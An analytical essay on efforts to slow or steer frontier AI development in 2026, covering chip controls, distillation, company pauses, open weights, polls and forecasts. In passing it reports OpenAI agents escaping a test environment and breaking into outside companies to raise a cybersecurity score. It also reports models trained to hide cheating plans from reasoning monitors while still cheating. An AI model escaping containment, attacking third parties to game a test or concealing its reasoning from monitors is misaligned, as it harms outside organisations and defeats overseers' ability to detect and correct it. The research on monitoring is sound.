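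Blocking distillation increases America's lead over China and so gives American companies more time to slow down. But it also makes Chinese progress less dependent on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead should block distillation, while one that wants AI to develop more slowly everywhere has some reason to be less strict.

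A bigger lead may not make Washington more willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian writes that she asked people there how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. She also examines the popular arguments that China's talent and electricity will let it catch up, and thinks neither would matter much during a slowdown. For example, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. If no lead is ever enough, the controls can slow China without making anyone else more careful.

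### What companies gave up by waiting

Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from February to June 2026. The model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws, including some that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

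Rivals kept developing models during the pause, and by the middle of June, OpenAI was selling ChatGPT 5.5, Google had released Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Zhipu had announced GLM-5.2. Anthropic still had the edge, because its Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than GLM-5.2 across a range of tests. Anthropic had held back a model for four months and remained competitive, which counts against the idea that any pause would ruin a company's business. But Anthropic started with a lead, and a company in third place might have lost much more.

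The delay affected customers' access to the model more than the pace of research, since Anthropic could continue to develop AI in the meantime. Its main benefit was time to repair software before attackers had a similar tool. That benefit would have ended as soon as somebody else released an equally capable model, however long Anthropic waited.

In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop when it has to, but it is weak evidence about whether developers would slow down voluntarily, since most companies would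 stop and investigate after such an accident even if they wanted to go as fast as possible.

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run without such a trigger. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start from November to January to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates the delay at two to three days when measured by capability rather than calendar time.

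Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases show that frontier AI kept advancing, but they are not evidence that Google sped up in response to Anthropic's announcement, because it must have trained the models before then. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

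Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. Outsiders also can't verify Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, because the company decides which work is exempt as safety research. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, dated 26 October, provides some evidence for the training delay. It mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The company therefore probably postponed something, but the filing doesn't establish how much.

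Investors did not punish the company, whose shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though funds that follow the MSCI indexes also had to buy them that day. If the announcement reassured customers or regulators, that may have offset some of the cost of the delay. Companies can maintain restraint under competition if it costs them little, but such restraint is also likely to be too small to change much.

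### Attempts to agree on a slower pace

In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should decide the rules. By the summer, Altman had told White House officials that developers would need to pace their work, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework.

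Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and asked the whole industry to slow down. President Trump called the affair a conspiracy, according to the podcast ChinaTalk. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, said on the podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make any agreed speed hard to enforce.

Competition law was another obstacle. Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming, according to the Associated Press, that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders was an illegal agreement between competitors. The suit may fail, because publicly supporting an idea is not necessarily an agreement. But competition law generally does forbid rivals to restrict output together, and the fear of being sued could keep companies from discussing the details of a slowdown even if the plaintiffs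 lose. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one.

On 12 June the Trump administration banned foreigners from using Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everybody. The next day Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and which cost less than a tenth as much to run as Fable 5. The ban showed that a government can stop people using a model almost overnight, but it also gave foreign customers a reason to choose a model that American officials could not switch off.

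In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither government has accepted a limit on how fast its own developers may advance AI, and two countries can accept guardrails and still race as fast as before, as companies can under the White House accord of September.

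In his second essay, Amodei turned to legislation, which would bind rivals without requiring them to trust each other. He still opposes a pause. The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would oppose a pause that included every relevant developer. His answer matters for negotiation because a leader who fears only unilateral restraint might accept a treaty, but one who wants the benefits of AI sooner might not.

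### Keeping the reasoning readable

Some choices have changed what developers build without necessarily changing when they build it. Reasoning models usually write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, and their developers can search this text for signs of cheating. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when developers penalise a model in training for writing down plans to cheat. The model learned to leave out the plans and went on cheating. In July that year, researchers from several leading companies urged developers to avoid training methods that would make the text less useful for monitoring.

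Competition could make it harder to keep models' reasoning readable. A model doesn't have to reason in words, and researchers at Meta had already trained one to pass strings of numbers from step to step instead. If that method became much more efficient than reasoning in words, a company that insisted on readable text would have to accept a slower or more expensive model.

So far competition has mostly affected who can read the reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers, because distillers used it as training material. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering the hidden text has fallen from 54% to under 1%. Distillers' efforts to steal the reasoning suggest that it still contains useful information. The companies can still monitor it, but outside researchers now need their cooperation to check it.

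### Releasing the weights

Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, the numbers a computer needs to run them, so that anyone can download and modify them. They have kept doing this because it helps them compete. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explains that a company without enough chips to serve its customers can let other businesses run the model. For example, if DeepSeek can't buy the best Nvidia chips, an American hosting service can buy them and run DeepSeek's models.

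If this explanation is right, American controls meant to slow Chinese AI also encouraged Chinese companies to give their models away. The controls are unlikely to be the only reason, since free models also attract users who would not otherwise try an unfamiliar company. Once a model's weights are published, they cannot be recalled. According to Epoch AI, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. If a company puts safeguards around a dangerous ability, people may therefore be able to get something similar without those safeguards within a few months.

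Refusing to publish weights also does no good unless other companies refuse too. If ten companies keep equally capable models closed and an eleventh publishes its own, everybody has access to a model that capable. Someone who worries more about concentrated power will see this as an advantage, because a single company can prevent a monopoly by publishing its weights.

### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made a similar commitment. Amodei hopes for this kind of imitation. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that the companies then become more interested in those practices.

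The practice has spread, but in a weaker form than promised. thezvi writes that evaluators have not received full employee-like access because companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR still learned enough inside Anthropic to estimate how much progress there had sped up, although the company redacted part of the analysis. Evaluators have done more to inform the public about AI companies than to change what the companies build. They would have more influence if a regulator could stop a training run based on their findings. Amodei has proposed a law that would require both access for evaluators and limits on dangerous models.

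### How large were the effects?

| Attempt | Observed change | Likely effect on pace or direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Chinese laboratories have about a sixteenth of American compute, partly for other reasons | Perhaps a few months added to China's lag |
| Malaysian chip permits | Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell about 80% | Unknown, because companies could rent instead |
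| Defences against distillation | Distillers collect 90–99% less from Anthropic | Up to about six more months of lag if the defences last |
| Holding back Mythos | Release about four months later | Part of Anthropic's lead lost, with little sign of slower research |
| Six-week training delay | Pretraining starts in January | Two to three days' delay in a simulation |
| Calls for a common pace | No binding limit | None measurable |
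| Published weights | Open models about four months behind closed ones | A large change in who can use and modify capable AI |

The controls have had the most effect where a government could restrict someone else's supply while giving up little itself. None of these attempts has visibly slowed frontier AI development in the United States, which sped up during 2026. It might have sped up even more without them, but any such effect was too small to distinguish from the overall acceleration.

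A determinist could fairly take this as support, but the companies restrained themselves only for weeks and on their own terms, and no government has yet limited the compute or automated research of its own leading developers. Outside limits on compute seem to have set Chinese laboratories back by months, despite chip smuggling, rented compute and distillation. American laboratories depend on the same chips, and the US government could restrict their supply more easily than it can restrict China's.

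## Surveys, open letters and forecasts

Whether the US government would restrict its own developers depends partly on what voters, researchers and the companies' employees want. Surveys can measure what people want and what they expect to happen, but not whether a restriction would work.

### What the public wants

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults said AI is moving too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Earlier results from Fox News (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*), Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov (2026) are similar, although the questions differ slightly.

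| Pollster and date (2026) | People asked | What they judged | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Registered voters | The use of AI | 60% | About 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | Adults | AI's advance | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Adults | AI's advance | 71% | Not given | 2% |
| AP-NORC, October | Adults | AI's development | 64% | 27% | 8% |

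Republicans and Democrats may have moved apart on the pace of AI during the year. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in October, about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats said so. Between the two polls, President Trump opposed a slowdown, but some of the change could reflect differences between the pollsters.

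These questions don't mention the possible drawbacks of a slowdown. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters that did. Eight in ten favored careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Yet when YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults in September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most wanted AI to slow down and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States could do both if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough to lose some of it and stay ahead. A poll that doesn't specify what China would do can't distinguish support for an agreement from support for slowing down alone.

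None of these polls asked whether anybody could slow or redirect AI. The closest is a Reuters/Ipsos survey of more than 4,400 adults in August 2025, in which 67% thought AI would have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. That could mean that nobody can stop AI, or only that its effects will be hard to manage. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* says the public regards AI's expansion as "all but inevitable", but this is the writer's interpretation, not a poll response. In the January Fox News poll, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, which is a doubt about the government more than about AI.

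In August 2023, 72% of American voters already wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. AI sped up over the next three years, so the support of a large majority is not enough by itself to slow it down. But no American government tried to do so, so those years don't show what would have happened if one had.

### What AI researchers want

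AI researchers are more divided. In its long-running survey, AI Impacts asks them which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 35% of the 675 who answered chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the next round 34% chose slower, 29% current and 34% faster. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

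AI Impacts published that round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the events that have since alarmed people in the industry. About 10% of the researchers it contacted replied. Employees of frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts drew its sample from conferences where those companies now publish less.

Respondents must also assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally". This makes the answers easier to interpret, but it removes the main obstacle to slowing down, which is that rivals might not. A researcher who picks "slower" could still want their own country to race if others did.

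In a more recent and much smaller survey, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% thought developers of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes what appears to be the same survey and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Both figures can be right if at least another tenth wanted to stop altogether. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error on the 40% would be between nine and ten points, so the survey can't show whether researchers have changed their minds since 2024.

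Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about whether regulators should set "red lines" that developers may not cross, and some explained why a remedy might be worse than the problem. Almost all favoured making companies more transparent, which is much easier to agree on because it doesn't require anyone to decide yet how fast AI should advance.

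*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals on when developers should build AGI. Safety researchers mostly answered "eventually, but not soon", but respondents showed little agreement within or between professions.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they wanted a slower pace of AI development but doubted that governments could arrange one. The paper proposes surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks of AI and how to address them. It predicts that the answers would be contradictory, with no clear majority, but that the survey might also reveal unexpected agreement between the two countries. That would be more useful to negotiators than another poll of Americans.

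### A request for brakes

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the American government to support international work on ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, so that the world has the option if it needs it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now.

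The statement also says that the world today "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories evidently think that somebody could build these tools, or they would have had no reason to ask, though a determinist can quote the sentence as an admission by insiders that nobody is in control. The signatories' position is close to the weaker reading of Buterin's "any of us", in which no company can change the pace alone but companies and governments together might.

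The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, which is 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of employees based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a higher rate. The other 96% of staff across the three companies may have disagreed or never been asked, so the count is better evidence of what the leadership thinks than of a consensus among staff.

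The signatories didn't all want the same thing either. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Both could sign because the statement doesn't commit signatories to using the tools.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thought the statement far too mild. He compared it to an announcement that a bridge could greatly improve people's commutes, made by engineers who disagree about whether the bridge is somewhat likely or almost certain to collapse. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean current models escaping from their test environments or future ones replacing humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought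 the ambiguity was right, because it let people with different fears support the same practical step.

Fist and Khan, by contrast, found "pacing" vague and warned that slowing AI could delay new medicines and other large benefits. They also worried that politicians would improvise draconian measures in a crisis, such as a ban on data centres. They therefore wanted experts to define in advance which automated research would be dangerous enough to limit. People who expect AI research to speed up enormously and people who doubt it will could then accept the same threshold, since the doubters would expect never to reach it.

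thezvi notes that other critics saw the letter as a first step towards international tyranny, or suspected the signatories of protecting their profits. The suspicion about profits isn't absurd, because a speed limit on everybody would help the companies already in front, but it doesn't show that the limit would be a bad idea.

### Forecasts that were too low

The signatories expect AI to advance very fast, and recent forecasting errors suggest they are right to take that seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

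| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
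| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Some forecasts did well. Todd finds that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario that many readers thought extreme. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on employment or national output so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that one group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same group underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points.

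Todd's main explanation for the low forecasts is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Over two years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. A forecaster unsure which trend would hold might sensibly have predicted 26-fold growth, and would have been too low by a factor of about 2.4 when the faster trend continued. Many forecasters faced this same uncertainty, so their errors were not independent. Many low forecasts may therefore result from a single surprise, and they don't show that the next set will also be too low.

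The wording of a question can matter even more than the trend. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, according to Portfolio.

Suppose now that forecasters correct all these mistakes and start predicting AI progress accurately. This would be good evidence that the trend is stable under the conditions they expect, but would reveal very little about what happens if somebody tries to change it. Imagine two forecasters who both expect capability to double ten times in some period if governments don't interfere, and who both give a binding limit on compute a 5% chance. One thinks the limit would have no effect. The other thinks it would cut growth to a single doubling. Their average forecasts are

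0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 10 doublings

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55 doublings

If no limit comes and capability doubles ten times, both will look very accurate, even though they disagree completely about whether people can control the pace. Only a limit would show which was right.

Asking directly what would happen under a limit is better, but the answers can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which predict what will follow if some event occurs, and from causal ones, which predict what the event will change. A government is most likely to limit AI after a serious accident. Companies might slow down after such an accident anyway, so even a correct forecast of slower progress in years with a limit could overstate the limit's effect. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions, but about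 a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at conditional ones.

Forecasts of disaster have a similar problem. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimists may expect governments to ban or curb dangerous AI, so citing their optimism as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake.

### Where the sense of inevitability comes from

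People who see the same benchmark results can still disagree about where AI is heading. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace much of the disagreement to beliefs about how technology has changed in the past. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, with sceptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change certain, and weak ones consider it likely. Transformationalists and sceptics disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run.

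The idea of a fixed acceleration is older than computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal extraction did not keep doubling at anything like that rate. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answers this kind of failure by arguing that each technology eventually levels off but a new one takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He extends the pattern back to the Big Bang, which many critics regard as closer to religion than to science.

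The computer scientist Vernor Vinge called the transformation inevitable as early as 1983. Ten years later he gave a new reason, that people would do whatever it took to build superintelligent machines first because the advantage would be so great. People who read this prediction might decide to behave differently.

Fisher and Severini interpret texts. They don't measure how many researchers hold these views of history, or whether those researchers held them before forming their opinions about AI. Progress since January 2025 has also made some kinds of scepticism much harder to defend. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. But these results don't settle whether societies have to adopt whatever they can invent, which is the part of the disagreement most relevant to Buterin's claim.

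### Can the belief make itself true?

Fisher and Severini also argue that believing in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. Game theory shows when that pressure could make the belief come true. In the earlier stag hunt between two countries, each should pause if it thinks the other is more than about 57% likely to do so. At 50%, racing is worth 41.5 points and pausing 39.5, so both race, which confirms their pessimism. At 60%, pausing is worth slightly more, so both pause, even though the technology and the danger are the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, each country would race even if it expected the other to pause.

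The Manhattan Project is a partial historical example. Physicists in Britain and the United States pressed for an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason. The project continued because by then it had other purposes and a great deal of money behind it. Investors' faith in AI's growth pays for data centres, and it may similarly start work that continues even if that faith proves mistaken.

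People can also become more hopeful about coordination. Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that humanity would handle AI wisely, largely because of the employees' statement, though he called the numbers guesses. A public list of names could matter in a stag hunt because it shows each company that its rivals' leaders also want the option to slow down. So far the list has changed expectations more than behaviour.

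Voters who feel helpless about AI still seem to want control over it. A truck driver told AP reporters that he could do nothing to control AI, but his top concern was still losing his job to it. In 2025, 67% of people polled expected AI to have consequences beyond our control, and in 2026, 64% said it was moving too fast. If both figures had come from a single survey, at least 31% of respondents would have held both views. Those polls can't show whether people who feel helpless put less effort into politics.

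An experiment could test this more directly by showing a random half of participants the case that AI's course is fixed, then measuring whether that half became less willing to support an agreement or to keep one. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment of this kind with voters or AI developers.
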